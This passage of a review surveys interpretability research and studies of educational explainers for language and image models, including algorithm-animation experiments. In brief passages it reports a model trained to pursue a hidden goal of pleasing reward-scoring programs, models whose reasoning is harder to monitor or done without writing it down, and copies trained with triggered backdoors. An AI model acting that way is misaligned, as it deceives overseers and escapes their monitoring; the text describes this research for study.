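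*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, gives the assumption partial support. Shone and Dunlap studied neurons, the small units inside a model's layers. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled up or down, to the model's state. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. But a state is the sum of a great many such contributions, and a list of ten tokens can show only a little of it.

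An experimenter who suppresses part of a model and sees only that the answer changes can mistake a minor contributor for the main cause. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines a model deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to get high ratings from the programs that score answers during training. These programs supposedly gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. When a user asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". This answer came mostly from a general habit with recipes, and the model's internal representation of the programs' biases contributed only weakly. Yet suppressing that representation changed the answer to "vegetables".

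A beginner using PatchLens could just as easily make the opposite error and dismiss a state that the model does use. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes to the answer operating in parallel on almost every prompt they studied, so blocking one route may change nothing because the others are enough.

### The check that saliency maps failed

A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a model's output, such as the ears in a photograph of a dog. In 2018, researchers tested these maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and drawing the maps again. A random network has learned nothing, so its map should look very different, but with some popular methods it hardly changed. Lincroft and colleagues, reviewing this work, note that the maps often look similar whether or not the model has learned anything. A plausible highlight around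 the dog's ears may do little more than trace edges in the photograph.

The test has since raised doubts about a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal states into many separate features. Some of these features clearly reflect what the model has learned, but the usual summary scores are often similar for features the tool finds in a network with random weights.

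If the same test were run on the explainers with random weights, Transformer Explainer would give nonsensical probabilities and Diffusion Explainer would produce no rabbit, so those parts of the display depend on what the model learned. The boxes, arrows and loops around them would not change.

### Newer image generators

Diffusion Explainer shows a model from 2022, and Stable Diffusion's own developers have since changed the design. Stable Diffusion 3, which Stability AI announced in 2024, replaced the U-Net with a transformer, making it a diffusion transformer, and used a training method called flow matching. Flow matching mixes image and noise in simple proportions:

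x = (1 − u) · x_0 + u · e

Here u rises from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. In the older formula, a pixel of 0.5 and a noise draw of −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, gave −0.2. Flow matching reaches the same ratio of noise to image when u is 3/7, which gives 4/7 × 0.5 − 3/7, or about −0.143. This is the old value divided by 1.4. Chen and colleagues put both methods into one general formula, in which the methods differ only in how strongly they scale the image and how fast the noise grows.

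The network in a flow-matching model usually learns the difference between noise and image instead of the noise alone, but Diffusion Explainer's main lesson, that the picture comes out of noise in many small steps, still holds. Luckily, its overview also leaves out the inside of the U-Net, so it needs little more than a new label to describe a diffusion transformer. A detailed drawing of the U-Net's layers would now show the wrong network.

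Token-by-token image generation departs much further from the diffusion process. OpenAI described the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 as autoregressive, meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece. Such a model introduces randomness each time it picks a token. It has no block of starting noise, which a user who learned about seeds from a diffusion explainer would expect. OpenAI's description may no longer apply, since a company can replace a product's model without changing the interface.

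### Newer language models

Transformer Explainer has aged better in one respect, because the parts of GPT-2 it teaches are also found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Lindsey and colleagues describe that model as a transformer with attention layers and layers of neurons that produces one token at a time.

Many newer models have parts that GPT-2 lacks. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. It has about 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. GPT-2 has no router and uses all its parameters for every token, so Transformer Explainer cannot show this routing.

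Current models also often write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may mistake the written steps for the whole process. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A display that follows one token at a time can give the increasingly inaccurate impression that the text is a full record of the calculation.

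How closely an explainer can match a current model depends on what the model's developer discloses. Developers who release usable weights must also disclose the architecture needed to run them, as Alibaba does for Qwen, IBM for Granite and Google for Gemma. Developers of the leading commercial models disclose less. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) complains that outsiders cannot tell whether findings about open models apply to laboratories' models with unpublished architectures, but expects some findings to carry over. Anthropic has disclosed enough for someone to draw Claude as a generic transformer, but an accurate diagram of a particular Claude model would need details that only the company has.

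### The product around the model

Even an exact diagram of the model would leave out the product built around it. Lincroft and colleagues argue that running larger open models on remote servers closes the gap with assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude in size but not in behaviour.

Prompt rewriting is a good example because it undermines an experiment that Diffusion Explainer teaches, in which the user changes one word of a prompt and compares the pictures. The comparison works in Diffusion Explainer because the rest of the prompt stays fixed. When OpenAI added the image generator DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023, it had the chatbot expand users' requests into longer prompts. Someone who types "a rabbit" may get a rabbit in a sunlit meadow because the language model added the meadow. If she then changes one word, the chatbot may rewrite the whole prompt, and she can't tell whether her word changed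 the picture.

Retrieval causes a similar confusion in text. If a product retrieves a web page with the wrong opening hours for a museum, the model may copy them correctly. The user needs to see the page to find the error, and studying the model's attention heads would be a roundabout way to look for it. Chatbots can have filters too, so a refusal, like Stable Diffusion's black image, may come from a filter rather than the model.

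### What researchers can read in a large model

Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how a model reached a particular answer, show that researchers are far from being able to fully explain a current model. If they could, designers could build explainers from their results. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model in which 30 million features, many of them matching recognisable concepts, replace the neurons. For each prompt, they calculated which features influenced which others, removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand.

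The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a route from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then, together with "capital", to "Austin", as well as a direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the team replaced the features for Texas with those for California in the original model, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is much better evidence of how the original model works than the graph alone, because the graph describes the replacement model.

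The method gave the team satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this figure isn't a success rate for ordinary conversations. Even the successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs include error terms that no one can interpret, and they take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model drew on one earlier word instead of another. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, put the effort at a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words.

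Lindsey and colleagues warned that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal. Her method would find such a goal one time in four and never raise a false alarm. If she finds nothing, her estimate should fall only to about 7.7 percent (7.5 / 97.5).

The Anthropic team built a replacement model because the original model's neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things at once. Research in 2026 suggests that neurons are easier to interpret than this implies. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, which weakens the case for a replacement model. In October, Cammarata published the essay *Neural Networks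 Are Already Clean*, which counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. Cammarata estimated that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these cases have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, though in an older model and with weaker tools. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single function.

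The first part of Shone and Dunlap's work shows why the definition matters. One neuron in a small Llama model becomes active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output the token "John". When they judged neurons by what they contribute, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron representing two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. They also found that a single fact is usually spread over many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to it.

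Someone who can read most of a model's neurons may still be unable to read the model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations among the expert neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons to stay within that limit, though these were a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to read those 286,000 neurons for a single token.

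Software can select and summarise the neurons, and Tigges and colleagues already use AI agents to describe them. Given such a description, another model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. That is impressive, but the comparison was with random text, and passages on closely related topics would be a harder test.

Two large research teams have given up complete explanation as their main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic in December 2026, towards catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Designers of public explainers will therefore probably have to work with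 partial findings about particular behaviours for some time.

### Same diagram, different behaviour

Training changes a model's weights but not its architecture. A model that refuses dangerous requests and one that helps with them can therefore have the same diagram, so readers can't tell them apart by studying it.

Two models with the same drawing can behave in opposite ways, even if each is a single artificial neuron. For example, a neuron could receive a 1 when a request is dangerous, multiply it by its weight, and refuse if the result is positive. It would refuse a dangerous request if its weight were 1 and comply if its weight were −1. The drawing would show one input, one neuron and one output in both cases.

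Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared open models with copies further trained to have hidden behaviours. Some copies had a backdoor, meaning they misbehaved only after a particular trigger. Each neuron in the original had a counterpart in the copy, and differences between these counterparts helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, whereas a diagram of the architecture would have been the same for both models.

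Many explainers show more than architecture. Transformer Explainer runs real weights on the user's text, so two models with different weights would usually give different probabilities. This makes live inference more informative than a diagram, but it reveals a difference only on the prompts that someone tries. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens. If one of those sequences triggered a backdoor, a user typing ordinary sentences would almost certainly never find it.

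Architecture does have some bearing on safety. The network in CNN Explainer can only choose among ten categories, so a reader can tell from its diagram that it cannot write malicious software, whatever its weights. The argument therefore applies only to models capable of the harm in question, including any general-purpose chatbot that can write software. Architecture can also affect how easily researchers find a problem. Cammarata reports that ordinary design improvements to an old image-recognition network, with no change in its size or training data, made nearly all the neurons in its last layer interpretable, where researchers had earlier found almost none.

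The same reasoning applies to products as well as models. Two companies could download identical weights and build different products, one with a filter for dangerous requests and one without. An auditor who read every neuron correctly would get the same result for both, and would have to send requests to each product to find out which one lets dangerous requests through.

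## Earlier experiments on algorithm animation and simulation

Even an accurate picture of a model may teach its users nothing, a problem computer science teachers met long before diffusion models existed. They have animated algorithms, which are exact step-by-step procedures for tasks such as sorting numbers, since the video *Sorting Out Sorting* in 1981. In *Algorithm Visualization*, Shaffer, Cooper and colleagues (2010) catalogued more than 500 visualisations and found that many were poor and most covered the same few easy topics. Students and teachers consistently liked them, but experiments gave conflicting results on whether students learned more with them.

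### What students do with an animation

*A Meta-Study of Algorithm Visualization Effectiveness* (Hundhausen, Douglas and Stasko, 2002) covers 24 of these experiments. In eleven, students who used a visualisation did significantly better than students who used a different one or none. Ten found no significant difference, and the other three fit neither description.

The meta-study also sorted the experiments by the theory of learning behind them. Saraiya's master's thesis, *Effective Features of Algorithm Visualizations* (2002), gives the count for each theory. The counts add up to more than 24 because some experiments tested more than one theory.

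| Theory | What it predicts | Experiments with significant results |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic fidelity | Students learn more from a display that closely matches an expert's mental picture | 3 of 10 |
| Dual coding | Words and pictures together work better than either alone | 1 of 2 |
| Individual differences | Some people gain more than others because of their abilities or ways of learning | 1 of 2 |
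| Cognitive constructivism | Students learn by doing something with the display | 10 of 14 |

In the last group of experiments, students chose the algorithm's input, predicted its next step, answered questions or wrote the program themselves. Hundhausen and colleagues concluded that how students use a visualisation matters more than what it shows them.

The counts support this conclusion only moderately. Because they are small, chance could explain part of the gap between 10 of 14 and 3 of 10, and counting significant results gives a tiny experiment the same weight as a large one. The conclusion also fits an experiment that Shaffer and colleagues describe, in which students who built their own visualisations from art supplies learned as much as students who built polished ones on a computer. But Duane Jarc found no significant benefit from adding questions to web animations of algorithms,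 and the students who simply watched did slightly better.

### Predicting the next step

Students who watch an animation often guess what will happen next. Byrne, Catrambone and Stasko (1999) suspected in *Evaluating animations as student aids in learning computer algorithms* that this guessing might explain any benefit of the animation, in which case students could get the same benefit on paper.

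Their first experiment used depth-first search, a way of exploring a network of points joined by lines. The search follows one path until it can go no further, backs up to the last point with an untried line, and continues from there. The 88 participants were undergraduates from outside computer science. All of them watched a six-minute lecture and read a three-page text, and then they split into four groups of 22:

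- One group watched an animation in which a circle moved through the network.
- Another watched the same animation, but it stopped at each new point and the students had to say where the search would go next.
- A third made the same kind of prediction from printed diagrams, and the experimenter corrected any mistakes.
- The last group got five more minutes with the text instead.

The second experiment had the same design but was harder. In it, 62 computer science students studied binomial heaps, which store numbers in a set of trees so that a program can quickly find and remove the smallest. This time the test also had conceptual questions, such as how long an operation takes in the worst case.

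| Group | Search, harder problems (out of 7) | Heaps, carrying out steps (out of 7) | Heaps, concepts (out of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animation with prediction | 5.73 | 5.13 | 9.93 |
| Animation only | 5.27 | 5.00 | 10.80 |
| Printed diagrams with prediction | 5.24 | 4.94 | 10.94 |
| Text only | 4.50 | 4.00 | 9.94 |

In the first experiment, the three groups with extra material averaged 5.41 on the harder problems, significantly more than the text-only group. The same comparison for heaps was not quite significant (p = 0.055). Students who made predictions using paper materials did about as well as students who watched the animation, and several of those who only watched made predictions aloud without being asked. None of the extra material helped with the conceptual questions.

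Byrne and colleagues did not attribute all of the benefit to prediction. No group looked at the printed diagrams without predicting, so the extra pictures may have helped by themselves. The experiments were also too small to show that paper and animation are equally good. In the first experiment, the animation group that made predictions scored 0.49 points more than the paper group, but the margin of error was about 0.9 points either way, so animation could have added more than a point or nothing at all.

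Prediction also did little to help students who had not understood the basics. In the heap experiment, those who made many mistakes while predicting tended to do badly on the test, and some of the weaker students drew structures that were not binomial heaps. They apparently could not work out what they had misunderstood from seeing the right answer after each mistake.

### Learning with the questions at hand

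In most of these experiments, as in an exam, students studied for a fixed time and then lost access to the animation. Kehoe, Stasko and Taylor (2001), in *Rethinking the evaluation of algorithm animations as learning aids*, thought this might hide the animations' benefits. They gave twelve computer science graduate students the questions at the start, let them keep all the materials and set no time limit. The subject was again binomial heaps, and most of the questions came from the earlier experiment. Six students had animations, and the other six had still pictures from those animations.

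The animation group averaged 20.5 correct answers out of 23, against 16 for the other group. Most of the difference came from four questions that asked students to carry out operations on a heap. All six students in the animation group also correctly answered a question about how binomial heaps resemble binary arithmetic, compared with only one in the other group. Animation may therefore help with more than procedure, though this evidence comes from a single question and twelve people.

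Five of the six students placed the animation beside the text or the code and went back and forth between them. One student compared the animation with the code for several minutes to find out why two cases in the code led to the same result. Kehoe and colleagues concluded that animations probably do little on their own and need other material or a teacher to explain them.

They also thought that animation made the subject less intimidating. The students with animations seemed more relaxed and spent about ten minutes longer on average, although the times varied too much for this difference to be significant. In the other group, one student joked that the session was "like torture", and another whistled through most of it.

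The students had the materials open in front of them when they were tested, but someone who has used Diffusion Explainer usually has to rely on memory when she later reads a news story about image generators or argues about one. Palmiter and Elkerton's experiment on teaching people to use software, which Byrne and colleagues also review, gives some reason to worry about this. Animated demonstrations made learners faster and more accurate at first, but a week later they had fallen behind learners who had not seen the animations. Palmiter and Elkerton suspected that people had copied the movements without thinking much about them.

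### Pace, examples and extra features

Saraiya tested individual features of a visualisation in two experiments on heapsort. Heapsort arranges numbers in a tree with the largest at the top, removes that number, rearranges the rest and repeats until all the numbers are in order.

The first experiment tested five versions on 66 students. The simplest had a "Next" button and a single prepared example, and students could not enter their own numbers. Saraiya expected it to do worst, but it had the highest average score, 14.6 out of 18, compared with 12.1 to 13.6 for the versions that let students enter their own numbers. The overall differences were not significant, so she designed a second experiment to find out what might have helped.

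This one had 44 students, eleven for each version:

| Version | Average score (out of 24) |
|---|---|
| Own numbers, continuous animation with adjustable speed | 10.2 |
| Own numbers, "Next" button | 16.6 |
| Own numbers, "Next" and "Back" buttons, prepared example | 22.3 |
| The same, with pseudocode and a study guide | 18.8 |

The first two versions differed only in how students controlled the pace. Those who had to press a button for each step scored 6.4 points higher than those who could only change the animation's speed. The prepared example probably explains most of the next gain, because six of the eleven students with a "Back" button never used it. Saraiya argues that the example helped because beginners don't know which numbers would produce the difficult cases, while a good example contains them all.

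Pseudocode (an algorithm written in a simplified programming language) and the study guide increased the average learning time from about 19 to 42 minutes without raising scores. *Effective Features of Algorithm Visualizations* (Saraiya, Shaffer and colleagues, 2004), a conference paper with the same title as the thesis, also reports no significant effect from pseudocode, guiding questions or the ability to go back. Each group was small, so a modest benefit might not have been detected. The gap between 10.2 and 22.3 is much harder to attribute to chance.

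These results strengthen the case for Diffusion Explainer's 13 fixed prompts. A newcomer who types her own prompt may well choose one that shows nothing interesting, whereas the pair with and without "pixar character" was chosen to make a difference visible. But in an experiment by Andrea Lawrence, students who entered their own data learned more than those who watched prepared examples. Her students used the animation in a laboratory session after class, so they may have known enough to choose useful data, while Saraiya's were mostly new to heapsort. If that explains the difference, an explainer should begin with prepared examples and let users enter their own later, as PatchLens does.

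Saraiya also asked students to rate the version they used from 1 to 5. The continuous animation got 3.5 and the best version got 4.4. Students who answered fewer than half the questions correctly still rated their animation fairly well, so favourable comments from users are weak evidence that an explainer teaches them anything.

### Moving pictures, still pictures and simulations

Researchers have run many more experiments on animation in subjects such as physics, biology and mechanics. Höffler and Leutner (2007), in *Instructional animation versus static pictures*, combined 76 comparisons from 26 studies and found an average advantage for animation of 0.37 standard deviations, which means the average learner who saw an animation would do better than about 64 percent of those who saw still pictures. Later meta-analyses that included newer experiments found an advantage of a little over 0.2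 standard deviations, which lowers the 64 percent to about 59 percent.

The advantage varied widely around this average. Höffler and Leutner found an advantage of 1.06 when people had to learn a physical procedure, and 0.76 when the animation was highly realistic, such as a video. A film of someone tying a knot shows learners what to do with their hands. A denoising animation doesn't teach a physical procedure, and its boxes and arrows don't resemble anything visible inside a computer, so these larger figures are a poor guide to how well it might work.

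A fair comparison is also hard to make. In the heap experiment by Byrne and colleagues, the animation showed intermediate stages that the printed answers left out. If an animation does better in such a test, the reason may be the extra information rather than the movement. In that case, a designer could show the missing stages as a row of still pictures, which users can compare without remembering the earlier ones.

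Good design may still matter more than the 2002 meta-study implies. *Empirical evidence that algorithm animation promotes understanding of distributed algorithms* reports significantly better understanding with an animation of a computation distributed across several processes. The animation's designers used three dimensions, added legends and tried to remove distractions. The common advice to accompany pictures with speech instead of writing has less support in computing. *Algorithm Visualization and the Elusive Modality Effect* (Zavgorodniaia, Tilanterä and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence that spoken explanations work better than written ones beside diagrams of a graph algorithm. Explainers with written captions probably lose little by omitting narration.

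Unlike an animation, a simulation lets the learner change something and see the consequences. *Simulations for STEM Learning* (D'Angelo, Rutstein and colleagues, 2014) combined studies of school pupils in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Pupils who used simulations scored 0.62 standard deviations higher than pupils taught without them. Pupils who used an improved simulation, for example one with added guidance, scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than those who used the unimproved version.

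### Why free exploration often fails

De Jong and van Joolingen (1998), in *Scientific Discovery Learning with Computer Simulations of Conceptual Domains*, reviewed the difficulties people have in working out a simulation's rules for themselves. Learners have trouble forming a testable idea, design experiments that cannot settle it, misread the results, and often have no overall plan. They may change several things at once, or look only for results that confirm what they already believe. Some try to produce an outcome they like instead of finding out how the simulation works.

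Each of these mistakes is easy to make with an image generator. A user who changes the seed and a word of the prompt at the same time can't tell which change caused a given difference in the image. A user who moves the guidance slider until the picture looks nice may stop at 7 without wondering what the setting does.

Help with these difficulties can be simple. De Jong and van Joolingen found good evidence for giving learners specific assignments and for providing information when they need it, and some evidence for starting with a simplified model and adding complications later. A teacher could give such an assignment by sending a class a failing network in TensorFlow Playground and asking why it fails.

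In *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?*, Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues (2011) compared discovery learning with other forms of teaching across many school subjects and kinds of task. Learners who discovered things without help did 0.38 standard deviations worse than those who received direct explanations. Learners who had help, such as feedback or worked examples, did 0.30 standard deviations better than those taught in other ways.

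HalVis added teaching support to algorithm animation in an attempt to improve on what *Designing Educationally Effective Algorithm Visualizations* (Hegarty, Hansen and Narayanan, 2002) calls a decade of disappointing results. It introduced a sorting method with an analogy to playing cards, then showed each step on a few numbers, and only afterwards let students try larger sets. It also asked students for predictions and gave immediate feedback on their answers to its questions. Students who used it did much better than those who had a textbook, a lecture, or a textbook and a conventional animation. However, the experiments compared whole packages, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the animation.

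Saraiya's study guide took up students' time and did not improve their scores, which is a reason not to add guidance for readers indiscriminately. For a diffusion explainer, a short question at the right moment is probably better. The page could ask what will happen to the picture at a guidance scale of 20, wait for an answer, and then show the result with a sentence about why the colours are so garish. The experiments with printed diagrams suggest that a row of still pictures would be enough for this.

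### From students to the public

Nearly all the people in the algorithm experiments were university students, and many received course credit for taking part. Those in the first experiment by Byrne and colleagues had above-average mathematics scores and had just attended a lecture on the subject. Visitors to a public web page have had no lecture and can leave at any time, so they may be much less willing than students in a laboratory to answer a question before each step, even if they would learn more by doing so. But the experiments held study time roughly equal, so they could not detect one possible benefit of animation, that people may stay longer when they enjoy it. Kehoe and colleagues saw signs of this, and it could matter more to a public website than to a course.

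The subject matter differs even more than the audience. Depth-first search and heapsort are small, exact procedures that their teachers understood completely. Each step had one correct answer, so a student who predicted wrongly could find out at once and work out why with enough thought. Test writers also knew exactly what a student who understood the algorithm should be able to do.

Some parts of a generative model are just as exact, such as what happens when a user repeats a request with the same seed, sets the guidance scale to 0 or lowers the temperature. Designers can ask people to predict these results and expect the older findings to apply reasonably well. They have much less evidence to guide them when they ask people to predict what a trained network will draw. Not even the model's developers could give a user a rule that predicts every case. She might correctly guess that adding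 "watercolour" to her prompt will soften the rabbit's outline, but with another seed the outline might stay sharp.

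## Controlled experiments with explainers of generative models

Researchers have tested explainers of generative models far less often than algorithm animations. Most experiments on these explainers used paid participants from Prolific, a research recruitment website. These participants are more like the general public than students who have just attended a lecture. But the sessions lasted about an hour or less, and the researchers did not always test whether participants had learned anything.

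### Preferences and ratings

For their study of Diffusion Explainer, Lee and colleagues recruited people who were interested in image generators and rated their own knowledge of AI at 3 or less out of 5, where 3 meant occasional use of AI tools. Each person used Diffusion Explainer and read a blog post about Stable Diffusion that ranked at the top of Google's results. Half started with the tool and half with the blog post, so neither had an overall advantage from coming second.

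Of the 56 people who passed the screening, 44 preferred Diffusion Explainer. Allowing for chance in a sample of this size, somewhere between 66 and 87 percent of similar people would probably make the same choice. Participants also rated how well each source explained particular topics, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Topic | Diffusion Explainer | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| How the prompt guides the image | 4.18 | 3.55 |
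| The guidance scale | 4.29 | 2.91 |
| The random seed | 4.25 | 2.88 |
| The effect of changing the prompt | 4.16 | 2.86 |

The gap is about twice as large for the last three topics as for the first. Those are the topics where Diffusion Explainer lets people change something and see a different picture, so the interaction itself may well have impressed them.

Lee and colleagues did not test learning, although their abstract credits Diffusion Explainer with "substantial learning benefits". Participants answered three easy questions after each source, and the study kept only participants who got at least two right both times. One question asked which guidance values Diffusion Explainer offers. Anyone who remembers a slider marked 0, 1, 7 and 20 can answer that without knowing what guidance does. To test learning, they could have asked what a picture looks like at a guidance value of 20, or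 whether the same prompt with a new seed gives the same picture.

Ratings also don't show whether participants misunderstood what they saw. Participants gave the animated trails of dots an average rating of 3.96, although the distances between the trails are unreliable. Someone who misread those distances could have found the display just as helpful as someone who did not.

In the comments, one participant compared the tool to "a cool game" of changing settings to get good-looking pictures, which is one of the habits that keep people from working out a simulation's rules. Another compared several results and concluded that the best guidance scale depends on the prompt, but we cannot tell from a few quotations how many others drew general lessons this way.

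Cho and colleagues got a similar result when they asked 145 people to compare an earlier version of Transformer Explainer with a blog post, and 74 percent preferred the tool. People comparing a polished new tool with an ordinary blog post can probably guess which one the researchers built, and some may favor it for that reason. Even if every answer was sincere, the preference doesn't show that people learned more from the tool, since students also liked algorithm animations that taught them little.

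### Quiz scores against a blog post and a video

Cho and colleagues then tested what people knew after using Transformer Explainer. They randomly assigned 90 people, 30 per group, to use the tool, read a blog post about GPT-2 or watch a series of videos by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. All had said they were interested in how AI generates text but did not understand it, although 30 percent came from computer science or information technology.

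Participants studied for up to 45 minutes and then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz without access to the material. The team had removed irrelevant parts of the blog post and the videos, and the quiz covered only what all three sources explained. Three instructors, two of whom co-wrote the paper, helped choose the learning objectives and review the questions.

The Transformer Explainer group answered 73.3 percent of the questions correctly, or about five out of seven. The video and blog groups scored equally low, and the Transformer Explainer group's lead over each was statistically significant (p = 0.021). These scores are much better evidence than a preference, because participants had to choose the right answer and could not consult the tool.

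The p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted. When the result goes in that direction, a one-sided test gives half the p-value of a two-sided test. One-sided tests suit cases where the opposite result wouldn't matter, but a teacher would want to know if a video worked better than the tool. With two-sided tests, both quiz p-values would be about 0.042, still just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values for overall learning experience would rise above it, from 0.026 to 0.052 against the blog and from 0.033 to 0.066 against the video.

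The exclusions are a bigger concern because they could have made the groups unequal. Cho and colleagues removed 38 of the 128 participants (30 percent) for failing simple questions about their material, rushing through the quiz, or spending five minutes or less on the material. These are sensible signs of inattention, but the checks came after the groups had used different materials, and the simple questions also differed between groups.

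Suppose two groups each start with 20 strong learners who would score 80 percent and 20 weak ones who would score 50 percent. If the checks remove ten weak learners from the first group, its average rises from 65 to 70 percent. If they remove five strong and five weak learners from the second, its average stays at 65. The first group then leads by five points even though its material taught no more than the second's. Nothing suggests that this happened with Transformer Explainer, but also analyzing everyone who took the quiz would show how much the result depends on the exclusions.

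The tool's advantage also varied by topic. Its users did better than blog readers on the question about temperature and top-k sampling (p = 0.011), and better than video viewers on the overall structure of a transformer (p = 0.026). They did comparatively badly on the feed-forward layer, which follows attention in each block and was the only topic without its own interactive elements. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that interaction helped people learn the other topics. The result is consistent with that explanation, but the quiz had only one question about the layer, which asked why a model needs it, and that question may have been harder.

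People may answer a question about sampling correctly and still hold an old misconception. One participant praised the temperature slider for helping them see "how much creativity I want it to have", which is the idea the team had hoped to replace. This participant had probably learned how the slider changes the output but kept the old explanation of why.

A smaller experiment with TransforLearn, the explainer of machine translation, gave a similar result. Lincroft and colleagues report that its users answered most conceptual questions more accurately than readers of a blog tutorial, and answered several of them much faster. The comparison involved only 16 computer science students, eight with each source. The blog also had little information about some of the parts that the questions covered, so some of the difference may come from the tool's content rather than its presentation.

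### The same tutorial with and without interaction

A tool and a blog post differ in wording, length and topics as well as interactivity. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) removed most of these differences by comparing interactive tutorials from Google with PDF versions of the same tutorials. A third group received no tutorial.

The 605 participants, all adults in the United States, were divided among the three groups and four topics (fairness, diversity, the assumptions built into datasets, and language models), with about 50 people in each combination. Participants answered two multiple-choice questions about a realistic scenario beforehand and two about another scenario afterwards. In one scenario, a lawyer has ChatGPT draft a court document that cites earlier cases, and participants had to pick out the possible problems and suitable remedies.

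The average scores afterwards, as percentages, were:

| Topic | Interactive | PDF | No tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions in datasets | 67 | 68 | 58 |
| Diversity | 81 | 74 | 71 |
| Fairness | 77 | 70 | 75 |
| Language models | 66 | 68 | 63 |

Zhao and colleagues then compared the groups across all topics, adjusting for their earlier scores. The PDF group scored about 1 percentage point lower than the interactive group (p = 0.642), and the group without a tutorial scored about 4 points lower (p = 0.127). Neither difference was significant. The interactive tutorials could be anywhere from about 7 points better than the PDFs to 5 points worse.

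The abstract is much more positive. It says that interactive simulations "effectively enhance AI literacy across topics", with greater transfer of knowledge and more confidence. This conclusion relies heavily on the interactive group's higher scores on three of the topics after the simulations. But the pre-test and post-test used different questions, so scores could have risen because the second set was easier.

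The fairness results suggest that this happened. The interactive group rose from 47 to 77 percent, but the group without a tutorial rose even more, from 39 to 75 percent. Without that third group, the researchers could easily have credited the tutorial with the whole 30-point gain.

Scores on language models fell in all three groups. The fall was significant in both groups with a tutorial (p = 0.01 for each) but not in the group without one (p = 0.11). The groups with a tutorial still finished slightly ahead, so the fall doesn't show that the tutorials did harm. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to understand than fairness or diversity because they are probabilistic and less intuitive. A harder second test would explain the fall just as well, and would also explain why scores fell in the group without a tutorial.

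The language-model tutorial was also a poor match for the questions. As Lincroft and colleagues describe it, users hide a word in a sentence and see which words a model would put there, then change the rest of the sentence and see how the list changes. This teaches people something about learned associations, but it helps them less in judging a lawyer's use of ChatGPT, where the main danger is that the model invents a case and the lawyer fails to check it.

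The evidence for transfer is mixed. Zhao and colleagues took it as a sign of transfer if people did about as well on the other topics as on their own. A group can meet this standard by doing badly on its own topic. The interactive language-model group did equally well on both, but its scores on language models had fallen. A direct comparison between the groups is more informative. People with an interactive tutorial did better on the other topics than people without a tutorial (p = 0.001), even after adjustment for their scores on their own topic. They did not do significantly better than people with a PDF (p = 0.19). Either kind of tutorial may therefore get people to think more carefully about AI in general, but interaction has not been shown to add to this effect.

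### Learning the parts or changing a state

Lincroft and colleagues compared two interactive tools to study what an explainer should let people do. Transformer Explainer takes users through the parts of a model, while PatchLens lets them read and replace the model's internal states. The team randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI, 32 to PatchLens with a guided tutorial and 29 to Transformer Explainer, and gave them 13 multiple-choice questions afterward.

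These questions are closer to everyday use than those in the earlier Transformer Explainer study, which covered topics such as the purpose of multiple attention heads. One is about how a chatbot's memory feature gets an old conversation to the model (the application adds the old text to the new input, and the model itself doesn't change). Others are about what it means when a model writes that it is 99 percent sure, and whether a chatbot's explanation of its own answer is a record of how it produced that answer. A person who can answer these questions has much of the correct and usable account that public legibility requires.

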